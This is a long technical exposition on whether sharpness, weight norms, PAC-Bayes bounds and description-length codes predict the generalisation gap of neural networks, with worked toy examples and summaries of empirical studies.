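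The curvature changes too. Suppose the loss is the squared error and the only training example is the input 1 with the label 1, which both settings fit perfectly. The curvature in w2 is 2·w1², which rises from 2 to 200. If we add 0.1 to w2, the output at (1, 1) goes from 1 to 1.1 and the loss rises to 0.01. At (10, 0.1), the same change doubles the output and the loss rises to 1. The path norm, |w1·w2|, is 1 in both cases.

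Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, use this freedom to make a general argument against sharpness as a proxy for generalisation. They prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose top Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. At a minimum, the trace is at least as large as the top eigenvalue, so it can also be arbitrarily large. For any network that generalises well, there is therefore another that computes the same function but is sharper than any given competitor.

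The version with finite steps fails in a similar way. If the weights are (0.1, 10), a step of length 0.1 can reach w1 = 0, where the network outputs zero for every input. Some rescaling always brings such a point within one step. Another definition measures the volume of the surrounding region where the loss stays low. Rescaling produces an infinitely long valley of equivalent weights, so Dinh and colleagues find that this volume is infinite for every minimum where the network doesn't compute a constant function, and it can't rank these minima.

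Dinh and colleagues show that curvature also changes when we describe the same functions with different parameters. If we replace a parameter θ with η = θ/10, the curvature in η is 100 times the curvature in θ. A substitution that stretches some regions of parameter space more than others can flatten one minimum and sharpen another, so even the ranking of minima by sharpness depends on the choice of parameters.

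The argument doesn't show that ordinary training reaches these distorted weights. Dinh and colleagues accept the reports that the well-generalising minima found in practice tend to be flatter, but argue that flatness alone can't explain why they generalise well. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, bring the problem closer to real training by studying networks with normalisation steps that cancel the effect of the overall size of the weights. They prove that, for these networks, training with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay has a matching run in which the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay varies. The two runs compute the same function at every step, but proxies that depend on the size of the weights can differ between them by orders of magnitude.

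### Repairs and their limits

The step size is the obvious thing to fix, since a change of 0.1 is small for a weight of 10 and large for a weight of 0.1. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, propose adaptive sharpness, which measures each change relative to the weight:

adaptive sharpness = largest value of L(w + ε) − L(w) over all ε with √( Σ (εi/wi)² ) ≤ ρ

In our example, raising both weights by 10% takes the output from 1 to 1.21 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Kwon and colleagues prove that adaptive sharpness stays the same under any rescaling of individual units that preserves the function. Cheng and colleagues apply the same correction to the Hessian by multiplying each entry by the sizes of its two weights. Offsets are harder to handle because a measure unaffected by rescaling must change each offset in proportion to its size, whereas Kwon and colleagues show that a measure unaffected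 by shifts of the offsets must use changes of a fixed size.

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) confirms that adaptive sharpness remains invariant to rescaling in residual networks and vision transformers. But it still depends on the size of the classifier's scores. Once a classifier has fitted every training example, larger scores push both the cross-entropy loss and the adaptive sharpness towards zero. Longer training alone can therefore make a network appear flatter.

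Rescaling individual units also leaves the path norm unchanged, whereas the spectral norm product is unchanged only when every unit in a layer is rescaled by the same factor. For example, if two hidden units each have an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, the spectral norm product is 1. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises the product to about 5.05 without changing the function.

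None of these repairs covers every change of weights that preserves the function. For example, if two hidden units both compute relu(x) and have outgoing weights a and b, their sum is relu(x) whenever a + b = 1, so (0.5, 0.5) and (10, −9) give the same function. The table compares these two networks with the one-unit network, again for a single training example with input 1 and label 1.

| Proxy | One unit, (1, 1) | One unit, (10, 0.1) | Two units, (0.5, 0.5) | Two units, (10, −9) |
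|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared parameter norm | 2 | 100.01 | 2.5 | 183 |
| Hessian trace | 4 | 200.02 | 5 | 366 |
| Adaptive Hessian trace | 4 | 4 | 2 | 724 |
| Path norm | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 13.45 |
| Spectral norm product | 1 | 1 | 1 | 19.03 |
| Size of the output at x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The path norm and the adaptive Hessian trace are each the same for both one-unit networks, but differ widely between the two-unit networks. With x1 as the input, all four networks compute feature A, so the path norm of A can be 0.71, 1 or 13.45, depending on the network.

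A more ambitious repair changes how we measure distance between weights. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher information, which measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the weights move. Its central lemma is that the resulting sharpness stays the same under any smooth change of weights that preserves the function at every setting. This covers rescaling but not the change from (0.5, 0.5) to (10, −9), which preserves the function only when both units have the same incoming weights. Dinh and colleagues had already raised another problem with such distances, which are zero along a valley of equivalent weights because moving along it changes no predictions. Any formula that divides by the distance is then undefined.

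The last row of the table is a simple case of the function norm, which Cheng and colleagues define from outputs alone. They run the network on a fixed reference dataset and, for each input, subtract the average score from the score of every label, because adding the same number to all the scores doesn't affect the predicted probabilities. Then

function norm = √( sum of the squared centred scores over all labels and reference inputs )

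The function norm depends only on a network's outputs on the reference data, so weight changes that preserve those outputs don't affect it. It therefore can't distinguish two networks that agree on the reference data and differ elsewhere. Doubling every score doubles the norm, even though the predicted labels stay the same. The norm also measures the size of the outputs, not the complexity of their pattern. For example, if three networks compute A, B and C, and each gives a score of 1 to the right label and −1 to the wrong one, each has a function norm of √512, or about 22.6, over all 256 strings.

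PAC-Bayes bounds have the same problem with rescaling, because the divergence usually compares distributions over weights. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, use the one-unit network to show that rescaling the posterior but not the prior can make the divergence arbitrarily large. Their practical fix is to search for the rescalings of the prior and posterior that minimise the divergence. The bound remains valid because rescaling doesn't change how likely each function is. In their experiments, the divergence typically shrank about fourfold.

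Rouchouse and colleagues also consider treating equivalent weights as a single object, which can never increase the divergence. In the earlier example with 1,000 settings, suppose that 500 of them compute the same function. Picking out one setting takes about 10 bits, but picking out the function takes 1 bit. For real networks, they replace the weights with the product of the weights along each path, together with the sign of each weight. This removes the effect of rescaling, but the new divergence is hard to compute even when both distributions are bell curves.

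Zhang and Louis favour a bound that depends on the probability that random weights fit the training data, not on the trained weights. The posterior is the prior restricted to the weights that fit, so if that probability is one in a million, the divergence between the two distributions is ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8. Rescaling the trained weights doesn't change the bound. Neither does the choice of optimiser, so the bound can't explain why one training method generalises better than another.

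### Penalties and measures

Weight decay, which penalises the squared parameter norm, often improves test performance. This does not show that networks with smaller norms have smaller generalisation gaps. Cheng and colleagues distinguish a useful penalty, which improves a network in a particular setting when added to training, from a useful measure, whose lower values go with smaller gaps across many networks, including those trained in other ways.

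The one-unit network shows how the first can hold without the second. Among all the weights that compute the same function, weight decay favours those with the smallest squared norm. In this network those are the balanced weights, such as (1, 1), where the squared norm is exactly twice the path norm. Weight decay therefore removes the arbitrary effect of rescaling and, in this case, penalises the path norm. The parameter norm of a network trained without weight decay still includes that effect. Cheng and colleagues suggest that weight decay may keep the layers in balance, which would explain why the parameter norm can still be informative within some families of networks.

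Sharpness, too, can be useful as a training penalty without being a reliable measure of generalisation. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. It often improves test accuracy. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) used proofs and experiments on two-layer networks to test whether flatness explains this improvement. In one setting, flatness guarantees good generalisation. In another, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and training for flatness doesn't find networks that generalise well. In a third, some of the flattest networks also generalise badly, but training for flatness still finds ones that generalise well. Low sharpness can't explain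 the success in the third setting, because the networks that generalise badly are just as flat, so the training method must also favour some other property.

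## How well the proxies predict the generalisation gap

We need experiments to tell which of these proxies work in practice, because most theoretical bounds are too loose to be informative about real networks, and many proxies are bounds whose constants researchers have dropped. In these experiments, researchers train many networks, measure their gaps, and check whether the networks with lower values of the proxy also have smaller gaps. They have made several such comparisons since 2019, and the results depend heavily on the scoring method.

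### More than 10,000 networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers on two datasets, CIFAR10 and photographed house numbers, and considered 40 measures for each network. The networks differed in seven hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training: the number of layers, their width, the learning rate (the size of each training step), the batch size (the number of examples per step), the weight decay, the rate at which training randomly switches off units, and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps). Training continued until the loss reached a fixed threshold, so all the networks fitted the training data about equally well.

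A good proxy gives the higher value to whichever of two networks has the larger gap. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, measures how often this happens:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs)

It is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and about 0 for guesses. Consider four networks that differ in depth and width:

| Network | Layers | Width | Gap (percentage points) | Proxy |
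|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | narrow | 14 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | wide | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | narrow | 34 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | wide | 30 | 4 |

The proxy orders four of the six pairs correctly, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. It does this only because deeper networks have both larger gaps and higher values of the proxy. To detect this, Jiang and colleagues compute τ within groups of networks that differ in a single hyperparameter and average the results. The proxy orders every pair correctly when only depth changes (networks 1 and 3, or 2 and 4), which gives a τ of 1, and every pair wrongly when only width changes (networks 1 and 2, or 3 and 4), which gives −1. The average is 0. In their real collection of networks, a measure that reflected depth perfectly and was otherwise random would have a τ of 0.362 but an averaged score of 0.11.

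Sharpness-based measures, including PAC-Bayes bounds, did best overall. Many norms did badly, and a bound based on the spectral norm product had a strong correlation with the wrong sign. Even the better scores were modest. Cheng and colleagues point to two measures from the study that combine sharpness with the parameter norm, which scored 0.360 and 0.398. A score of 0.398 means that the measure ordered about 70% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Removing the norm made little difference.

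### Success in the worst setting

An average can hide a complete failure, such as the example proxy's failure on width. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that a theory of generalisation should make reasonable predictions across all the settings under study, so they judge each measure by its error rate in its worst setting. The example proxy is wrong half the time on average but always wrong in its worst setting. By this standard it does worse than a coin toss, which is wrong half the time in every setting.

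Dziugaite and colleagues used the same two datasets and varied the depth, width, learning rate and number of training examples. They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of training runs. For every measure, they found some change of settings where it always wrongly predicted whether the generalisation gap would grow or shrink.

This standard is severe because, with enough settings, even a useful measure is likely to fail completely in one of them and then score no better than a useless one. The results for single hyperparameters are more informative, and the best proxy depends on which one varies. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set. Norms did best when the learning rate changed. No measure was reliable for every change of width or depth, although some PAC-Bayes measures were reliable across a large share of those settings.

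Dziugaite and colleagues don't require a proxy to succeed under every conceivable change, and they use a linear classifier to show why. A support vector machine picks the smallest weights that separate two classes by a fixed margin, and a valid bound on its error rises with the norm of those weights. The norm can indicate low error because of how the training method chose the weights, even though doubling the weights afterwards changes none of the predicted labels. Such a proxy may work for one training method and fail for another.

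### Small changes in training

The two large comparisons check whether a proxy moves in the same direction as the gap. Zhang and Louis also check how much it moves. They alter training in ways that barely affect the test error, and call a measure fragile if its value or trend then changes drastically.

Their main example is the path norm of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, trained on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. With the optimiser stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm starts at about 100,000 and falls steadily as the training set grows. With the optimiser Adam at the same learning rate, it is near 0.1 and no longer falls steadily. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and falls by four orders of magnitude as the training set grows. Their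 version of the path norm is divided by the square root of the number of examples, but this accounts for only a factor of about 22. The test error is nearly the same in all three cases.

The path norm can also keep changing after the network has fitted every training label. In one run with Adam, it rose from about 0.01 to 1 as training continued, while with SGD it slowly declined from about 500. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam keeps increasing the classifier's scores after the predicted labels have stopped changing.

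To compare many measures, they define an instability score. Take all pairs of runs on the same dataset and architecture whose test errors differ by at most one percentage point. Then

instability score = median of |ln(value in one run) − ln(value in the other)|

If a typical pair of runs has values of 10 and 20, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. Raising e to the power of the score gives the factor by which two runs typically differ, here 2. The table gives scores across two datasets and three architectures, with different optimisers, learning rates, stopping rules and random seeds.

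| Measure | Instability score | Typical factor between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0 | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes, adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| PAC-Bayes, prior centred at zero | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| Parameter norm | 0.90 | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 1.07 | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialisation | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| Spectral norm product | 65.5 | about 10²⁸ |

A second version of the score subtracts the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed. The large scores remain large, so most of the instability comes from the hyperparameters. But a low score doesn't make a measure useful. The parameter count is perfectly stable because it doesn't depend on training, yet it predicts the gap poorly for the reasons given earlier.

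Zhang and Louis also tested the training schedule from the previous section, which inflates the weights without changing the function. In the networks it applies to, multiplying the weights by c divides the gradient by c, so the learning rate has to be multiplied by c² to change the direction of the weights by the same amount. If the weights grow by an extra 0.1% at every step, they are about 22,000 times as large after 10,000 steps. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude under such schedules, while the test error stayed close to 10%.

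### Measures that miss the difficulty of the data

The PAC-Bayes measure with its prior centred at zero is more stable than the path norm, and many researchers consider it one of the most reliable proxies. For n training examples, Zhang and Louis compute it as

√( (‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(n/δ) + 10) / n )

where ‖w‖ is the parameter norm, σ is the width of the posterior and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The difficulty of the data can affect this number only through ‖w‖ and σ. ResNet-50 makes more errors on CIFAR10 than on FashionMNIST, and fewest on MNIST, and its error falls at different rates as the training sets grow. The measure gave almost the same curve for all three. It also responded poorly to wrong labels in the training data. With SGD, it stayed between about 12 and 13 as the share of wrong labels increased. With Adam at the same learning rate, it rose from about 3.6 to 4.7.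 All these values are far above 1, so they are useless as bounds on the gap.

A tighter bound can have the same weakness. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues proposed compression bounds, which apply PAC-Bayes theory to a compressed copy of the network. Zhang and Louis tested versions in which a few thousand adjustable numbers determine all the weights, and rounding those numbers shortens the description further. A short description gives a small divergence, so the bound can be close to the compressed network's actual error. Lotfi and colleagues argued that their bounds were tight enough to explain generalisation.

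Zhang and Louis object that the bound's tightness comes from the training error of the compressed network rather than from the complexity term added to it. The training error is large, and it rises with the number of examples until it is close to the test error. The divergence, which is supposed to measure complexity, stays almost flat as the training set grows, for both CIFAR10 and MNIST. If the divergence is constant, the complexity term halves whenever the number of examples quadruples, however hard the task is. The bound is still valid and useful as a guarantee for the compressed network, but it does little to explain why the original network, which fits its training data almost perfectly, also does well on new data.

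### The probability that random weights fit the data

Zhang and Louis prefer the bound based on random weights, which the previous section introduced. Let P be the probability that a network with random weights, before any training, labels all n training examples correctly. Statisticians call this the marginal likelihood. For two categories, the bound is

−ln(1 − error) < ( ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ) / (n − 1)

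The bound applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the training data. It can fail with probability δ because of an unlucky training set and with probability γ because of an unlucky draw. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, P is e⁻²⁰⁰⁰, and δ and γ are both 0.05. The right-hand side is then about 0.20, so the bound on the error is about 18%. If the labels are instead random and all labellings are equally likely, P is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The right-hand side is then about 0.69 and the bound is about 50%, the error rate of a coin toss. The bound is lower for data that random networks are more likely to fit.

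In the experiments, this bound rose with the share of wrong labels and ranked two-category versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10 in the right order. Zhang and Louis also applied the same pixel shuffle to every MNIST image. This leaves the task unchanged for a fully connected network, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, and the test error stayed at about 3% and the bound at 14%. When they shuffled the training and test images independently, the error rose to about 50% and the bound to 53%. The path norm under independent shuffling ranged from 0.1 to 6.6, depending on the optimiser and the stopping rule, and was sometimes lower than for the unshuffled images.

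The comparison wasn't entirely neutral, because Louis had proposed the bound with Guillermo Valle-Pérez in 2020. The bound also ignores the trained weights, so it is stable by construction but can't compare optimisers. P is far too small to estimate by sampling random networks, so researchers approximate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes extremely wide networks. This approximation leaves out feature learning, the way real networks change their internal representations during training.

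Zhang and Louis discuss these limits and two other objections. The first is that a proxy should perhaps change with the optimiser, because the optimiser affects which function a network learns. They agree that a proxy should change when the test error changes, but object to large changes when the error and the predictions stay nearly the same. The second is that better versions of the proxies already correct for the size of the weights. They reply that they tested several such versions and still found reversals. But their own scores partly support the objection, because adjusting the PAC-Bayes measure for the size of each weight cuts the typical factor between runs from 1.7 to 1.1. They also defend the Gaussian process as a reference point. If it stopped following the test error in some setting where a corrected proxy still followed it, they would count that in the proxy's favour.

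### Keeping sharpness and complexity separate

PAC-Bayes theory suggests that the generalisation gap depends on both sharpness and complexity, but the combined measures did little better than sharpness alone in 2019. Cheng and colleagues suspected that merging the two into one number with a fixed formula loses information. They keep the two separate and predict that one network has a smaller gap than another only when both its sharpness and its complexity are lower. The Pareto contradiction rate is the share of these predictions that are wrong.

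| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.45 |

The two measures give no prediction for networks 2 and 3, because one network is sharper and the other is more complex. They give a prediction for each of the other five pairs. Only the prediction for networks 2 and 4 is wrong, because network 2 is lower on both measures but has the larger generalisation gap. The error rate is therefore 1/5, or 20%.

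For each combination of dataset, architecture and optimiser, Cheng and colleagues trained at least 48 networks with different hyperparameters and kept those with a training loss of 0.01 or less. They tested sixteen pairs of measures, formed from four kinds of sharpness and four kinds of complexity. Two of the sharpness measures are the trace and the top eigenvalue of the adaptive Hessian. The other two replace its extremely small changes to the weights with changes of a definite size. For the trace, this version is

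large-scale sharpness = average of [ L(w + σ·|w|·δ) − L(w) ] / σ²

where L is the training loss and δ is a separate random number for each weight, drawn from a standard bell curve. The main experiments use σ = 0.5, so a typical change is about half the size of the weight.

The table gives contradiction rates for networks trained with SGD. The first number in each cell is for the ordinary trace and the second is for large-scale sharpness. "Without normalisation" means the network lacks batch normalisation, a step that rescales the activations during training.

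| Complexity measure | ResNet18, CIFAR10 | ResNet18 without normalisation, CIFAR10 | WideResNet without normalisation, CIFAR100 | Six collections pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function norm | 1.2% / 1.5% | 4.1% / 1.5% | 27.7% / 31.3% | 2.2% / 2.7% |
| Parameter norm | 3.5% / 3.0% | 49.5% / 3.4% | 51.0% / 40.0% | 41.0% / 30.7% |
| Path norm | 15.1% / 8.6% | 61.0% / 5.1% | 56.9% / 41.9% | 51.9% / 36.1% |
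| Spectral norm product | 54.0% / 14.0% | 80.6% / 4.4% | 53.0% / 38.5% | 53.3% / 32.7% |

The size of the change to the weights matters much more than the choice between trace and top eigenvalue. For ResNet18 without normalisation, switching to large-scale sharpness cuts the rate for the parameter norm from 49.5% to 3.4%. Sharpness on its own shows the same pattern. For ordinary ResNet18, the trace puts 55.4% of all pairs in the wrong order, which is worse than guessing, while large-scale sharpness gets 13.3% wrong. This may be because the curvature of the loss becomes tiny once a network fits its training data confidently, whereas large changes to the weights can still cause mistakes.

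The function norm, which depends only on the outputs, is the most dependable of the four complexity measures. Its advantage is clearest in the last column, which pools 223 networks from two datasets. But about 82% of the possible pairs in that column combine networks from different collections, so the pooled rate mostly reflects how well a measure separates datasets and architectures. Jiang and colleagues designed their averaged score to discount this kind of success. The function norm's performance also depends on the measure it is paired with. For ResNet18 trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, its rate is 44.1% with the ordinary trace and 3.6% with large-scale sharpness. The parameter norm still works well in some settings, such as ordinary WideResNet trained with SGD, where its rate with large-scale sharpness is 2.1%.

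These rates are lower than they would be if every pair counted. Suppose two measures each misorder 20% of pairs, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 68% of pairs and are both wrong on 4%, so the contradiction rate is 4/68, or about 6%. The rate falls from 20% to 6% partly because the harder pairs are excluded. So the 1.5% for ResNet18 without normalisation isn't directly comparable with the 16.2% of all pairs that the function norm alone misorders.

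The function norm may also predict the gap well simply because it grows with the network's confidence. Cheng and colleagues define the gap as a difference in loss, and a classifier's loss usually depends on its confidence as well as on how many mistakes it makes. If a network choosing between two labels gives the wrong one a score 2 points above the right one, the cross-entropy loss is about 2.1. Doubling all the scores raises the loss to about 4.0 and doubles the function norm, though the network makes exactly the same mistakes. The function norm might therefore predict overconfidence on new examples better than it predicts the error rate, which Jiang and colleagues used for their gap. The section on sensitivity covers a rival predictor, the effective degree, which unlike the function norm measures how complicated the pattern of outputs is.

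The generalisation gap of WideResNet without normalisation remains unexplained. The best of the sixteen pairs of measures is wrong on 27.7% of its predictions, even though it makes no prediction for pairs of models on which its two measures disagree. The function norm alone misorders 29.1% of all pairs of models. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measures of the same two factors would help or whether a third factor is missing.

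### A limit on every bound

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) shows that no measure can give a uniformly tight bound on the error of overparameterised models, which have more than enough parameters to fit their training data. A bound is uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every training method and every source of data.

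The 8-bit strings illustrate the difficulty if coin tosses decide the correct label of each of the 256 strings and 64 of the labelled strings serve as training data. One training method ignores the data and, by luck, outputs the correct function. Another memorises the 64 labels and tosses new coins for the other 192 strings. Both methods produce a random-looking function that fits all the training examples, so no calculation from the function and the training data can reveal which method produced it. The lucky method makes no errors, while the memorising method is wrong on about half of the 192 unseen strings, or about 37.5% of all strings. A valid bound has to allow for the memorising method, so it is far too high for the lucky one.

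This example relies on labels without any pattern and on an implausibly lucky training method. A bound may be tight for a particular training method on photographs or text if it assumes something about that data. The obstacle also concerns how close a bound is to the true error, and a proxy can rank ordinary networks well even when its values are far from their true errors.

### What to infer from a low value

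A low value is most informative when the networks being compared resemble those in the tests. If two versions of ResNet18 have the same training data and optimiser, and one has both lower large-scale sharpness and a lower function norm, it probably has the smaller gap in loss. The same comparison is much less reliable for WideResNet without normalisation. A lower path norm is weak evidence if the networks had different optimisers or learning rates, because those choices alone can change the norm by several orders of magnitude. Success on small image classifiers may not carry over to other models. Sharpness did well in 2019 but had the wrong sign for the CLIP models described in the first section.

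A single norm or sharpness value usually supports no conclusion without a comparison, because there is no general threshold for a low value. A PAC-Bayes bound that includes all its constants is an exception. If it limits the gap to 0.05, that guarantee holds with the stated probability, whatever the architecture. However, the guarantee applies to the randomised or compressed network in the theorem and does not automatically extend to the network that someone plans to use.

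Labelled examples kept out of training are usually enough to measure one network's generalisation gap. With 10,000 such examples and an error rate of 10%, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that this gives a sharp estimate, but they think it explains essentially nothing about generalisation. Proxies are more useful to researchers who want to explain the gap, and to engineers who have too few labelled examples to set any aside.

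## Description length

In terms of description length, an object is simple if a short message can specify it. As with the spam filter in the first section, the message has to cover both the model and the labels, so the description length is the codelength of the model plus the codelength of the labels given the model. The label term is the total cross-entropy loss. The model term depends on the code, and most of the disagreement is about which code to use.

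### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it and stops. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A string of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string. The definition also covers features, because listing a feature's outputs for all 256 inputs in a fixed order gives a string of 256 bits.

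No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity could not be above a million. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that any formal system also has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, above which nobody can use it to prove a lower bound on the complexity of a particular string, although almost all long strings exceed that limit.

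Any compression method gives an upper bound on the complexity, because a compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the original. If the compressed file is large, that may be only because the method missed a pattern.

### The choice of language

The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. In a language with a shortcut for parities, a description is either a 0 followed by an 8-bit mask, which marks the bits whose parity the feature computes, or a 1 followed by the full list of 256 outputs. The mask for A is 10000000 and the mask for B is 01110000, so both features take 9 bits. C is not a parity, so it takes 257 bits. In a second language, the mask marks bits that must all be 1, so A and C take 9 bits and B takes 257. A third language has both shortcuts and needs one more bit to indicate which one a description uses.

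| Shortcuts in the language | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parities | 9 bits | 9 bits | 257 bits |
| Conjunctions ("all of these bits are 1") | 9 bits | 257 bits | 9 bits |
| Both | 10 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits |

These toy languages are much weaker than real programming languages, in which a programmer can define a missing shortcut. The invariance theorem relies on this ability. By this theorem, a string's complexities in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant that depends only on the languages. The constant is roughly the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. If defining conjunctions takes 100 bits in a language that lacks them, describing C in that language takes at most about 110 bits instead of 257.

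People often cite the theorem as a reason to ignore the choice of language, which is reasonable when the objects' complexities differ by much more than the constant. A constant of 100 bits hardly matters when comparing a file with a complexity of one billion bits to one with two billion. It matters a great deal for features A, B and C, whose descriptions are shorter than the constant. Changing the language can also reverse the order of two enormous objects if their complexities differ by less than the constant.

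### Two-part codes

The two-part code follows the definition of description length directly. The sender and the receiver both have the inputs, and only the sender has the labels. The sender first transmits a model and then the labels, encoded with the probabilities that the model gives them:

two-part codelength = L(model) + Σ −log2 p(yi | xi)

where L(model) is the length of the model's description in some agreed code. The minimum description length principle says to choose the model with the smallest total.

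Suppose two features predict yes/no labels that are evenly split. The first takes 10 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while the second takes 200 bits and is right 99% of the time. Encoding each label takes 0.469 bits on average with the first feature and 0.081 bits with the second.

| Examples | Labels alone | 10-bit feature, 90% right | 200-bit feature, 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|
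| 10 | 10 bits | 15 bits | 201 bits |
| 100 | 100 bits | 57 bits | 208 bits |
| 490 | 490 bits | 240 bits | 240 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 479 bits | 281 bits |

With fewer than 19 examples, the shortest message is just the list of labels. From 19 to about 490 examples, the 10-bit feature gives the shortest total. Beyond that, the 200-bit feature does, because its better predictions save more than the 190 extra bits needed to describe it. The best model therefore depends on the amount of data.

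Two features with equally long descriptions can also differ in how many examples it takes for their rules to save as many bits as they take to state. In the language with both shortcuts, B and C each take 10 bits to describe. Without its rule, each value of B takes 1 bit, so the rule saves 10 bits after 10 examples. C is usually 0, and a code that uses only this fact takes about 0.34 bits per value, so the rule for C needs about 30 examples to save the same amount.

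The naive code for a neural network stores every weight as a 32-bit number, so a network with a million weights takes 32 million bits. Encoding the 50,000 labels in CIFAR10 without any model takes only 166,000 bits. Rounding the weights and deleting unimportant ones shortens the code, but seldom enough to close a gap this large.

### Variational codes

Most weights don't need 32 bits of precision. A variational code replaces each exact weight with a probability distribution, and a wider distribution means a less precise weight. With a prior P and a posterior Q, as in the PAC-Bayes bounds, the codelength is

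KL(Q‖P) + average over Q of [ Σ −log2 p(yi | xi) ]

with the divergence in bits.

The "bits-back" argument shows why describing a model can take fewer bits than naming one exact setting of its weights. In the earlier example, 500 of 1,000 equally likely settings fit the data equally well, and naming one of them takes about 10 bits. Any of the 500 will do, so the sender can let a separate message of about 9 bits determine the choice. After decoding the labels, the receiver can work out which 500 settings were available and recover the separate message from the choice. Subtracting those 9 bits leaves about 1 bit for the model itself.

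*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) classifies the variational code as a kind of two-part code. It uses such codes to measure how easily a small decoder can read a property from a network's activations, a use covered in the section on decoding.

### Prequential codes

A prequential code never transmits the weights. The sender and the receiver agree on an architecture, a training procedure and the random numbers that the procedure will use. They then proceed in blocks:

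1. The sender transmits the first block of labels without a model.
2. Both sides train the same network on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender encodes the next block with that network's predictions, and the receiver decodes it.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has all the labels.

The receiver can then train on the full dataset and obtain the same final network as the sender. The total codelength is the sum of the network's losses on each block, measured before it trains on that block.

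Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no labels. The first 100 take 1 bit each to encode, the next 400 take 0.5 bits each and the last 500 take 0.2 bits each, for a total of 400 bits. If the final network would encode all 1,000 labels in 100 bits, the other 300 bits measure the information needed to learn the network. A network has a short description in this sense if it can learn its function from few examples.

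The description length here depends on the choice of learner, just as it depended earlier on the choice of language. Suppose a learner starts with all 256 parities as equally likely and rules out those that disagree with the labels so far. Each informative label takes 1 bit to encode and halves the number of remaining parities, so learning A or B takes 8 bits in total. This learner cannot represent C. A learner that starts with the 256 conjunctions instead takes 8 bits to learn A or C, but it cannot represent B.

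Description length also depends on which final loss we subtract from the codelength. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 random labels. Its training loss is close to zero, but each new label still takes at least 1 bit to encode. If we subtract the final training loss, the description length is at least 1,000 bits, which consist of memorised labels. If we subtract the final loss on new data, the description length is about zero, because the network has learned nothing that helps it predict new labels. The research below includes examples of both choices.

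### Do deep networks compress their data?

In 2018 it was unclear whether encoding data with a large network could produce a shorter message than using no model, once the message included the description of the network. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared the codes on MNIST and CIFAR10. The table gives codelengths in thousands of bits.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
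|---|---|---|
| Labels without a model | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational | 22 to 24 | 89 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The two-part figures cover only the weights, so the full totals are higher still. The variational code compressed the labels, but the models that gave the shortest variational codelengths were small and predicted poorly. On CIFAR10, the best of them classified fewer than 70% of the test images correctly. The prequential code halved the variational codelength with a network that was right about 93% of the time. It used about 0.9 bits per label in total, compared with 3.3 bits without a model.

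The size of the difference between the codes was surprising because, in classical statistics, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all approach the same length for large n, with the same penalty per parameter as BIC. However, deep networks violate the assumptions behind this result. Blier and Ollivier could not say whether the variational code did badly because of its simplified posterior, imperfect optimisation or a problem with Bayesian codes for such networks.

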